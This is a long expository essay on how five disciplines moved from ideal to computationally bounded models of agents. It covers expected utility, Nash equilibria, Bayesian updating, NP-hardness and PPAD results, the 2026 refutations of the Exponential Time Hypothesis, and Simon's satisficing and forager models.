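# From Ideal to Computationally Bounded Agents: How Five Disciplines Made the Change and What It Means for Embedded Agents

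## The ideal agent and what it gets for free

An ideal agent is a model of a decision-maker that finds the best choice, or the best-supported belief, with no limit on time, memory or information and no penalty for using them. Economics, game theory, Bayesian statistics, learning theory and cognitive science each started from some version of it. Each later built models of bounded agents, which face a limit or a penalty on at least one of these, partly because people do not behave like the ideal and partly because no machine could. The versions of the ideal differ a good deal. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) compared the meanings of "rational" in artificial intelligence, economics, philosophy and psychology, and found no unified definition even within artificial intelligence. But in every version the agent at some point takes the best member of a very large set,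 and the model leaves out the work of finding it.

### Five ideals

The expected-utility maximiser of economics chooses among prospects. A prospect $P$ lists possible consequences $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with their probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, and the agent picks the prospect with the highest value of

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

where $u$ measures how much the agent wants each consequence. For an agent who cares only about money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the prospect is worth nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent maximises such a sum if its preferences meet three conditions: it can rank all prospects without going round in circles, it regards none as infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third prospect into two others never reverses their order. These conditions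 concern the pattern of choices and contain nothing about how the agent arrives at them, which makes the cost easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* spells out what economic man must already have: complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem.

Researchers in artificial intelligence write the same ideal for a whole course of behaviour. In the notation of *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), the perfectly rational agent is

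$$f_{opt} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{f} V(f, E, U)$$

Here the function $f$ maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action, and $V$ is the value, under the utility $U$, of following $f$ in the environment $E$. The maximum is over all such functions, including those that no machine could compute in time to act.

In game theory the best choice depends on what the other players choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Writing $s_i$ for player $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's, the condition is

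$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$. John Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), described it as a list of strategies that "counters" itself, since each one earns its player the most obtainable against the rest. The player gets the calculation free, along with a correct forecast of what the others will do. Memory is free too, and that matters once a game repeats. Suppose two players each pick one of two moves, ten times over. A complete strategy then has to name a move for each of 349,525 possible histories.

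The Bayesian updater holds a probability for every hypothesis $H_j$ and revises all of them when evidence $E$ arrives:

$$P(H_j \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}{\sum_k P(E \mid H_k)\,P(H_k)}$$

The revised probabilities are its posterior, and the ones it started with are its prior. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, calls the rule rigid, meaning that learning $E$ fixes the probability of $E$ at 1 and preserves every probability conditional on $E$. The agent thus settles its response to all possible evidence when it chooses the prior, and never has to rethink anything. It can store that prior without using any resources, and it can add up the denominator, which has a term for every hypothesis. It also knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Finally, it assumes that the truth is somewhere on its list. Statisticians call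 it misspecification when the truth is not on the list, and faster calculation does not fix this.

The ideal learner starts from $m$ examples, say patients with their symptoms $x_i$ and diagnoses $y_i$, and from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that turn symptoms into a diagnosis. It returns the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples:

$$\hat h = \operatorname*{argmin}_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

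The ideal learner is assumed to search $\mathcal{H}$ without using any computation. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every yes-or-no rule, five yes-or-no symptoms allow $2^{32}$ rules, about 4.3 billion, and a sixth symptom raises the number to about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. By contrast, learning theory treated data as scarce from the start, because statisticians had long counted examples.

Cognitive science uses the ideal agent as a model of a person. The psychologist specifies a task and the statistics of the environment, works out which behaviour would score best, and predicts that people will behave that way. Suppose someone judges the width of a block by sight and touch. Both senses are unbiased, their errors are independent, and touch has twice the standard error of sight. The most accurate estimate gives sight a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, because each weight is proportional to the inverse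 square of that sense's standard error. In predicting that people will make this estimate, the psychologist assumes that they can do the arithmetic and, less obviously, that they know how reliable each sense is. The psychologist also assumes that people are solving the task as described, though they may be solving a different one.

### How much that amounts to

Suppose an agent reasons about 30 yes-or-no facts. A full probability table needs one entry for each combination of answers, or $2^{30}$ = 1,073,741,824 entries. To learn that one of the facts is true, the agent strikes out half the entries, adds up the remaining 536,870,912 and divides each by the total. A laptop can manage that. With 60 facts, which is still not many, the table has about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ entries and, at eight bytes each, fills more than nine million one-terabyte disks.

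The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought this was enough to reject Bayesian updating as an account of reasoned belief. Feldman (1989), reviewing Harman's book *Change in View*, summarised his argument that the updater needs prior probabilities for an enormous set of conjunctions, more than anyone could represent. The argument is incomplete as it stands, because an agent can have the probabilities without storing the whole table. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, arranges the same 30 facts in a Bayesian network, which records only how each fact depends on the few that influence it directly. With five such influences per fact, the network needs $30 \times 2^5 = 960$ numbers instead of the billion in the full table.

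The saving depends on the assumption that influence in the world is mostly local, and on how well the agent builds the network. The chapter's example of a burglar alarm has five variables. The network needs only ten numbers if the designer adds causes before effects, but a bad ordering takes 31, as many as the full table. Even with compact storage, inference in such networks is still intractable in the worst case, according to the chapter.

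### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and reduction

"Intractable" has a technical meaning based on how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Let $n$ be that size, such as the number of facts or cities in the problem, and count the steps a method takes in the worst case. The method runs in polynomial time if the count grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. At $n = 60$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs 216,000, and a method that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. A machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes the first in under a millisecond and the second in about 36 years, which doubles if the problem includes one more fact. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible", but it is a rough one, since a method that takes $n^{100}$ steps runs in polynomial time and is still impractical.

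NP is the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. It includes all the easy problems and many that look hard. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

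A reduction translates any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, in polynomial time. A fast method for B would then solve A as well, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one translates a known NP-hard problem into it. A translation in the opposite direction would not show that the new problem is hard.

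For example, an expected-utility maximiser hosting a dinner party might assign each guest list a utility equal to the number of guests if all of them are friends with each other, and zero otherwise. Nothing is uncertain, and the utility of any given list is quick to compute. Yet a host who always finds the best list can also determine whether the network contains a group of mutual friends of any given size, which is the general form of Fortnow's problem. Choosing the guests is therefore NP-hard, although the formula for $V$ does not show this.

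Most claims that an ideal agent is infeasible assume that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time methods. That is the expected answer to the P versus NP question, which is still open as of December 2026. These claims also concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, a proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that no fast method solves every instance, but it doesn't show how often the hard instances occur. Fortnow points out that even then, practical solvers could work very well on the problems people care about.

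In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution when it is built from three-part "or" conditions that must all hold. It held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$ and $n$ variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the new algorithm's running time is roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$, which is below every $2^{cn}$ for large enough $n$ but still far from polynomial. NP-hardness results still stand. Lower bounds derived from ETH have lost their support, though some may turn out to be true for other reasons. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$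 variables and clauses, so it doesn't help an agent that has 60 facts to handle. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), expects that no version of it will ever beat the solvers already in use.

### Agents inside the world

In most of these ideals, the agent also has the convenience of being outside whatever it reasons about. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world, and other agents in the world can predict it.

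Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, and that it is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings, so it can reason about and alter itself. They contrast it with "dualistic" agents such as AIXI, an uncomputable ideal learner that acts on its world from outside. An embedded agent has to be bounded, because a table with an entry for every state of the world would have to fit inside the world along with everything else.

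### From the ideal to a bounded model

Someone who wants to bound an ideal agent, or to judge another person's attempt, can work through seven steps.

1. State what is free. The usual candidates are the list of options, logical consequences, calculation, memory, and the assurance that the model is right. A free item that nobody has written down tends to survive into the bounded model.
2. Price it. Find out how time or memory grows with the size of the problem, using an algorithm for the upper limit and a reduction as evidence for the lower one.
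3. Choose the resource to limit. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), calls "bounded rationality" something of a catch-all phrase, covering everything from cognitive biases to limits on communication. An agent short of memory and an agent short of time behave differently, so the model has to name its shortage.
4. Choose where the limit enters: restrict the machine, charge a price, replace the procedure, or weaken the comparison.
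5. Restate the standard of success. If no permitted agent can match the ideal choice, distance from that choice is a poor measure of how well an agent does.
6. Recheck the old theorems. Their proofs used the free items. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating, and the theorem that unlimited players betray each other in every one of a fixed number of rounds can fail once their memories are small.
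7. Test the result, against behaviour if the model describes people and against running programs if it is a design. Fix the cost of thinking before the test, because a cost chosen afterwards can fit almost any behaviour.

A single example shows how the four options in step 4 differ. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, mention a chess program that always chooses the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. A designer who restricts the machine looks for the best program that this computer can run, so the maximum over all functions $f$ becomes a maximum over a finite machine's programs. Charging for time means subtracting an amount from a move's value for every second spent choosing it. To replace the procedure, the designer might have the program stop searching once it finds a move that meets a set standard, which is called satisficing. To weaken the comparison,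 the designer keeps the program unchanged and requires only that its results over many games come close to those of the best of, say, twenty fixed playing styles. The program's regret is its shortfall against that best style.

The choice also determines who does the optimising. If the machine is restricted, the designer searches for the best program, without the program having to verify that it is the best. If the agent itself must decide whether each second of thought is worth using, it has a second problem to solve, which Russell and Subramanian say is often harder than the first.

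### When each discipline moved

The disciplines went through these steps decades apart. In economics, Herbert Simon asked in 1955 for an agent with realistic information and computing capacity, and Christopher Sims treated attention as the scarce resource in 2003. In computer science, Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning required it to take only polynomial time. Joseph Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* traces players with limited computing power back to Abraham Neyman in 1985 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1986. For Bayesian statistics the usual date is 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed statisticians how to approximate a posterior by random sampling. John Anderson's programme of explaining thought as an optimal adaptation to the environment also dates from 1990. It kept most of the ideal, and in 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the version that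 accounts for the computation thinking requires.

| Discipline | Date of the move | What became scarce | Where the limit entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 1955 (Simon) | Computation and information | New procedure: stop at a good-enough option |
| Learning theory | 1984 (Valiant) | Running time and examples | Restricted machine; success means being probably and approximately right |
| Game theory | 1985 (Neyman), 1986 (Rubinstein) | Memory | Restricted machine (Neyman); price on the machine's size (Rubinstein) |
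| Bayesian statistics | 1990 (Gelfand and Smith) | Computing time | New procedure: sample from the posterior |
| Cognitive science | 1990 (Anderson), 2020 (Lieder and Griffiths) | Computation in the head | Price on computation, explicit in the later work |
| Economics, second move | 2003 (Sims) | Attention to information | Limit or price on the information taken in |

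## Working out what the ideal would cost to compute

To work out how much computation an ideal requires, we first have to state it as a computational problem, specifying the input, how to measure its size, the required output and how exact that output must be. Small changes to the problem can greatly change how much computation it requires, as they do for Bayesian updating and Nash equilibrium.

### Bayesian updating

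In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990), Gregory Cooper analyzed how much computation Bayesian updating requires. The task is to compute the exact probability of one node in a given Bayesian network. Input size is measured by the space needed to write down the network. A short input can represent an enormous table, so compact storage doesn't make the problem easier.

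Cooper's reduction translates a 3-SAT formula into a network. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$$

Each variable becomes a node that is true with probability 0.5. Each bracketed clause becomes a node that is true exactly when the clause holds, and an output node is true exactly when both clause nodes are true. The eight possible combinations of variable values are equally probable. The left clause fails only if all three variables are false, and the right clause fails only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_3$ is false. The other six combinations satisfy the formula, so the output node has probability 6/8, or 0.75, of being true.

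An agent that can compute this probability can multiply it by 8 to get the number of solutions. In general, a formula with $n$ variables whose output node has probability $p$ has exactly $2^n p$ solutions. Deciding whether $p$ is above zero is therefore enough to solve 3-SAT, so inference is NP-hard. Translating a formula into a network takes little computation if the network joins the clauses in a chain, two at a time, so that no node needs a large table. For example, a formula with 60 variables and 250 clauses becomes a network whose tables hold 3,056 numbers in total.

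Counting solutions also seems to be harder than finding one. If every clause has two parts instead of three, polynomial-time methods can decide whether a solution exists, but nobody has such a method for counting the solutions. An agent may thus find it easy to check whether something is possible but hard to compute its probability.

Without evidence, an agent can estimate the probability that a node is true by simulating the network from causes to effects many times and counting how often the node comes out true. About 18,500 simulations put the estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence, however large the network is. But an updater has evidence, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993) that even a rough estimate is then NP-hard to compute in general.

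To see why, suppose an agent learns that the output node is true and can quickly estimate the probability that $x_1$ is true given this evidence, with an error below 0.5. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has $x_1$ true. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has $x_1$ false. The agent fixes $x_1$ to that value and repeats the step for the remaining variables. After $n$ rounds it has a full solution, if there is one. Even estimating the probability to within 0.49 is therefore NP-hard.

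Inference is easy in some networks. In a chain of 60 yes-or-no facts, each depending only on the one before, the agent finds the probability of the last fact by updating two numbers 59 times. That takes 236 multiplications, although the full table has $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ entries. A similar method works whenever only one path connects any two nodes. It fails in Cooper's networks because $x_1$ reaches the output through both clauses.

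Treewidth measures how far a network is from a tree, after one links each node's parents to each other. With $n$ yes-or-no facts and treewidth $k$, standard methods take roughly $n \cdot 2^{k+1}$ steps. For 60 facts, that is 3,840 steps at treewidth 5 and about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ at treewidth 40. A designer can therefore keep inference tractable by limiting the treewidth, but this leaves out some real dependencies. Computing a network's treewidth is itself NP-hard, so an agent that inherits a network may not be able to find out quickly whether its treewidth is low.

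### Nash equilibrium

Complexity theorists classify the problem of finding an equilibrium with PPAD, a class Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, rather than with NP-hardness. Every finite game has an equilibrium, and the usual techniques for proving NP-hardness don't apply to problems that always have a solution, as Rubinstein (2016) explains in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. (This is the complexity theorist Aviad Rubinstein, not Ariel Rubinstein, whose 1986 model penalized players for using larger machines.)

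PPAD is built around the end-of-line problem. Picture $2^m$ points, each labelled with $m$ bits, and arrows between them such that every point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The machine receives two circuits: $S$ computes the next point on a line and $P$ the previous one. The point $0^m$, whose bits are all zero, starts a line. The task is to find a point $x$ with

$$P(S(x)) \neq x \quad \text{or} \quad S(P(x)) \neq x \neq 0^m$$

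This means a point where some line stops, or where a line other than the given one starts. There must be such a point, because the line from $0^m$ passes through finitely many points and can't run back into itself. If it did, either some point would have two arrows leading into it or $0^m$ would have one. With three bits, the line might go from 000 to 101, then to 011, then to 110, and stop there. With 60 bits, it might pass through more than $10^{18}$ points.

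PPAD contains every problem that reduces to end-of-line, and a problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if end-of-line also reduces to it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2009). Both results allow a small error, because an exact equilibrium among three players can require irrational probabilities, which no machine can print in full. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no player in an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategies. According to *PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022), Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for an error that shrinks exponentially with the size of the game,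 and Chen and colleagues proved it for one that shrinks only polynomially.

The reduction from lines to games uses a continuous function $f$ that maps a cube to itself and leaves a point in place only near the end of a line. Two players each choose a point in the cube. In Rubinstein's version, Alice wants her point to match Bob's, and Bob wants his to match $f$ of Alice's. Both are satisfied only when they choose the same point $x$ and $f(x) = x$, so an equilibrium of the game can be used to find the end of a line.

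How much computation it takes to find an equilibrium matters to anyone who uses equilibria to predict behaviour. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) argues that if a specially designed central algorithm can't find an equilibrium, separate selfish players are even less likely to reach one.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

If $\epsilon$ stays fixed as the game grows, the price falls. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta, in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies* (2003), imagined drawing actions at random from an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ actions each. Some number of draws proportional to $\log n / \epsilon^2$ reproduces every relevant payoff to within $\epsilon$. So an approximate equilibrium exists in which each player mixes only that many actions, and an algorithm can find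 it by trying all such mixtures, in time

$$n^{O(\log n/\epsilon^2)}$$

This is called quasi-polynomial time because the exponent grows, but only logarithmically. For 1,000 actions, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is already about $10^{30}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, even ignoring the constants, the small mixtures would contain about 1,000 actions, the full number available.

Rubinstein proved that, for some fixed $\epsilon$, essentially no faster method exists if a conjecture called ETH for PPAD is true. Under this conjecture, solving end-of-line takes about $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the two circuits. Rubinstein's reduction turns end-of-line into a game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ actions. Since $\log_2 N = \sqrt{n}$, we have $N^{\log_2 N} = 2^n$, so a method for games that took substantially fewer than $N^{\log_2 N}$ steps would disprove the conjecture.

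Two papers from 2026 extend this result. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, considered errors $\epsilon$ that shrink as the game grows. Earlier lower bounds had an exponent of about $\log N/\epsilon$, while the algorithm's was $\log N/\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, these exponents differ by a factor of a hundred. Golowich closed this gap, up to lower-order terms, for errors well above $1/\sqrt{N}$. The proof assumed both ETH for PPAD and a second conjecture, "PCP for PPAD", which implies that approximate equilibria of certain many-player games are PPAD-hard to find, even when a fraction of the players may ignore their incentives. OpenAI has since produced a proof of the second conjecture, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), so Golowich's bound now needs only ETH for PPAD.

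Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, asked how closely polynomial-time algorithms can approximate an equilibrium. The best known error is about 0.3095 for two players and 0.5 for three, and it approaches 1 as players are added. An error of 1 is worthless, because every combination of strategies achieves it. Deng and colleagues proved, again under ETH for PPAD, that for every error below 1 there is some fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error. Their reduction builds a larger game in which each player names a sequence of move combinations from the original game, and a filter keeps the average payoff low. Unless the players' choices reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player could switch to a sequence with a payoff of almost 1. An approximate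 equilibrium of the larger game must therefore reveal one of the original.

For two-player games, there is still a wide gap between the errors known to be easy to achieve and those known to be hard, because Rubinstein's theorem doesn't say how small its fixed $\epsilon$ is. Deligkas and colleagues made a similar complaint about hardness results for games with many players, which didn't rule out a fast method with an error of 0.001, probably good enough for most uses. They gave explicit numbers for polymatrix games, in which every pair of players plays a separate two-player game and the payoffs add up. When each player has two actions and may use an action only if its payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the best reply's, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every $\epsilon$ below 1/3, and a polynomial-time algorithm exists at exactly 1/3.

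### What the refutation of ETH changed

Several of these results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and others are often mentioned together with it although they never needed it.

| Result | Assumption | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, and approximate inference with evidence, take more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Near-exact equilibria take more than polynomial time | End-of-line has no polynomial-time method | Unchanged |
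| Approximate two-player equilibria take quasi-polynomial time | ETH for PPAD | Unchanged |
| Approximate equilibria with high total payoff take quasi-polynomial time | ETH | A slightly weaker bound under another hypothesis |
| Only small treewidth makes inference fast | ETH | Unsupported in full; a partial bound under another hypothesis |
| Finding the largest group of mutual friends among $n$ people takes $2^{cn}$ steps | ETH | False |

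Like OpenAI, Anthropic published a refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on October 16 with no human input. Both companies' algorithms count solutions as well as detecting them. Inference in Cooper's networks amounts to counting solutions, so these are also new algorithms for exact inference.

For some problems the old lower bound is now wrong. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the new algorithms carry over to every problem that can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. One such problem is independent set, the search for a large group in which no two members are linked. A group of mutual friends is an independent set in the network of people who are not friends, so the algorithms also help the dinner-party host of the previous section,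 at least in theory. They don't carry over to the travelling salesman problem, as Computational Complexity noted, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Many other bounds survive in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. According to SH, no algorithm decides every logical formula of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The refutations don't contradict SH, because they lower the exponent by less than any fixed power. The paper also gives a rule for restating old results. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into a problem of size about $s^b$, then SH rules out algorithms for that problem that take $2^{O(L^{1/b-\varepsilon})}$ steps. The restated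 bounds are weaker by an arbitrarily small amount in the exponent. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) derives bounds from another conjecture, about how the time needed to find $k$ mutual friends depends on $k$.

The result on high-payoff equilibria is an example of such a repair. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium...* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) proved that a polynomial-time method for finding an approximate equilibrium with good total payoff would solve SAT in about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. That implication still holds, and the new algorithms are far slower than $2^{\sqrt{n}}$. For a million variables, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the hypothetical method, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, while the exponent in the new bound is about 967,000. SH therefore still rules out the polynomial-time method. It also rules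 out running times of $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$, a lower bound only slightly weaker than the one from ETH. Golowich's separate bound for free games, in which a referee puts independent questions to two cooperating players, was also derived from ETH. It seems recoverable in the same way, because the proof leaves a similar margin in the exponent.

Treewidth is a harder case. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), used ETH to argue that no property of a network's shape other than low treewidth could make inference easy. Under SH, Cooper's reduction recovers part of this result. It produces networks whose treewidth is at most proportional to the size of the formula, so by Brunner and colleagues' rule no method handles all networks of treewidth $k$ in $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$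 steps times a polynomial. Inference is therefore slow in the worst case when treewidth is high, but some other structural property could still make it easy.

The new algorithms refute ETH, but Deng and colleagues point out that they do not contradict ETH for PPAD. Its usual statement is that end-of-line takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ steps, where the tilde lets the exponent be smaller than $n$ by logarithmic factors, and the new algorithms save only factors of this kind. A version that demanded $2^{cn}$ steps for circuits with $n$ gates would have been refuted too, because a 3-SAT formula can express an end-of-line problem using a number of variables proportional to the number of gates. The analogy with ETH is no longer much of a reason to believe the conjecture. A better reason, which Rubinstein also cites, is that any method that only runs the circuits, without looking at how they work, provably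 needs exponentially many runs.

### Reading the answer

Hardness proofs concern the worst inputs. As Vassilevska Williams and Williams tell their students in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (2024), SAT solvers often work very efficiently in practice, though some practical instances defeat them. For Bayesian networks, the hard cases used in the proofs involve extreme probabilities. Cooper's clause nodes have probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, and the argument about approximation depends on evidence that may be extremely improbable. Dagum and Luby showed in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997) that random sampling gives good estimates quickly if no conditional probability in the network is extreme and there are few pieces of evidence. An agent in a noisy world may therefore have an easier problem than one reasoning about a logical puzzle. Someone bounding a Bayesian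 agent should check which kind of problem it faces before treating NP-hardness as a reason to give up on accurate estimates.

It is also easy to mistake an asymptotic result for a practical one. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the trouble to 1965, when Jack Edmonds had no exact term for an efficient algorithm and settled on "good". The ETH refutations are an extreme example. Szeider's figure of $2^{131071}$ was for the better of OpenAI's two algorithms, and the one in the main text is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reports that, according to Anthropic's own paper, the algorithm's bound in terms of clauses beats trying all assignments only once the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000. The base-2 logarithm of the number of atoms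 in the observable universe is about 266, so an agent inside the universe could not write down an input on which the method helps.

Better engineering won't make these sizes practical. Majdoddin compared the Anthropic algorithm with the best existing ones rather than exhaustive search, and improved it where the improvement could be proved. For counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover fell from $2^{33858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$. For general 3-SAT, it fell only to an estimated $2^{8.6 \cdot 10^9}$ variables. Majdoddin also calculated that no algorithm built on the same grid-like scheme can outperform the best existing ones on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, whatever its constants.

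The remaining mistake is to treat a conditional result as proved. People used ETH for 27 years, and much of their confidence in it came from failed attempts to find a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that such failures are worth noting but are not mathematical evidence. The post gives a better reason to believe that P and NP differ, because a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. That is still not a proof, so careful modelers name the conjecture a bounded model depends on, and readers can then tell which results to withdraw if the conjecture fails.

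A few lower bounds don't depend on unproven conjectures. Rubinstein proved that finding an approximate equilibrium among $n$ players, for some fixed error, takes exponentially many look-ups in the table of payoffs. The proof counts only look-ups, so it would hold even if P equalled NP. The bound applies to players who learn about a game by looking up the payoffs of particular combinations of moves, but not to players who can reason from a short description of the game.

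## Letting the agent stop searching: economics after Simon

An agent that cannot find the best option in time can still stop at one that is good enough. Herbert Simon built a theory of choice on this idea in two papers. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he kept the basic parts of the economist's model: a set of possible actions, the outcomes each might lead to, and a payoff for every outcome. He simplified each part until a person could plausibly use it.

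### Simon's procedure

Simon replaces finely graded payoffs with coarse ones. Someone selling a house might treat any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory, so the payoff $V(s)$ of an outcome $s$ is either 1 or 0. A sensible seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but may never get to choose between them. Simon argued that buyers may turn up one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next.

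With payoffs of this kind, the agent first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes and then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. Simon thought chess players work this way. White picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks Black's replies, and drops the move if one of them is good. Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allowed about $10^{24}$ variations in two middle-game positions, but his procedure examined fewer than 100.

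The same method works for goals that have no common unit. A job-seeker can set a minimum $k_i$ for salary, climate and every other consideration, and accept the first job for which $V_i \ge k_i$ on all of them, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, machine-learning engineers do something similar when they maximise a classifier's accuracy and only set limits for its running time and false alarms.

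There may be no option that meets the agent's standard, so Simon let the standard change. The standard, which he called the aspiration level, rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when the search goes badly. The agent can also respond to failure by considering more actions, and Simon described an organism as more persistent if it relies more on this response than on lowering its standard. In 1956 he named the whole strategy satisficing.

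Coarse payoffs do not by themselves make a hard problem easy. The dinner-party host who wants the largest group of mutual friends faces an NP-hard problem, and so does a host who would accept any group of at least 40, if the network is large and 40 is close to the most it contains. Satisficing saves work when good-enough options are common. If one option in 20 is acceptable and the agent examines them in random order, it needs about 20 inspections on average, whether the list has a thousand options or a billion. A satisficing model that predicts a short search therefore includes an assumption about the world, that good-enough options are common, as well as one about the agent.

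### A forager that doesn't need to be clever

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon examined how the environment can simplify an agent's choices. He imagined an organism that needs only food and wanders over a network of points, a few of which hold a meal. $d$ paths lead onward from each point. The organism can see $v$ moves ahead and make $H$ moves between meals before it starves. It walks at random until it sees food, then goes to it, eats, and rests if it has time left.

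Each move brings about $d^v$ new points into view. If a fraction $p$ of points hold food, scattered at random, and the organism has to keep $v$ moves in reserve to reach what it sees, then its chance of starving before the next meal is

$$Q = (1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^v}$$

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each point, the organism sees three moves ahead, and $H - v = 100$. It sees 1,000 new points per move and 100,000 before time runs out, so its chance of starving is $Q = 0.9999^{100{,}000}$, or about 0.000045. That is about once in 22,000 searches, although the organism has no map, no probabilities and no utility function. Simon argued that an organism with several needs could manage in much the same way, by attending to whichever store was running low.

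The formula also shows how much the forager's survival depends on its environment. If food is ten times rarer, the chance of starving jumps to 37%, and it is nearly as high if the organism sees two moves ahead instead of three. Simon's network also keeps branching, so the paths ahead never lead back to the same points. On a square grid, an organism that sees three moves ahead discovers at most seven new points per step, and it needs food at about one point in 70 to be as safe as Simon's. It needs even more food if it wanders back over old ground. *4.3 Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose simulation of Simon's model, shows that direct movement and good vision matter for finding food when it is rare. A designer who copies the forager's rule may therefore find that it fails where food is rarer or paths overlap.

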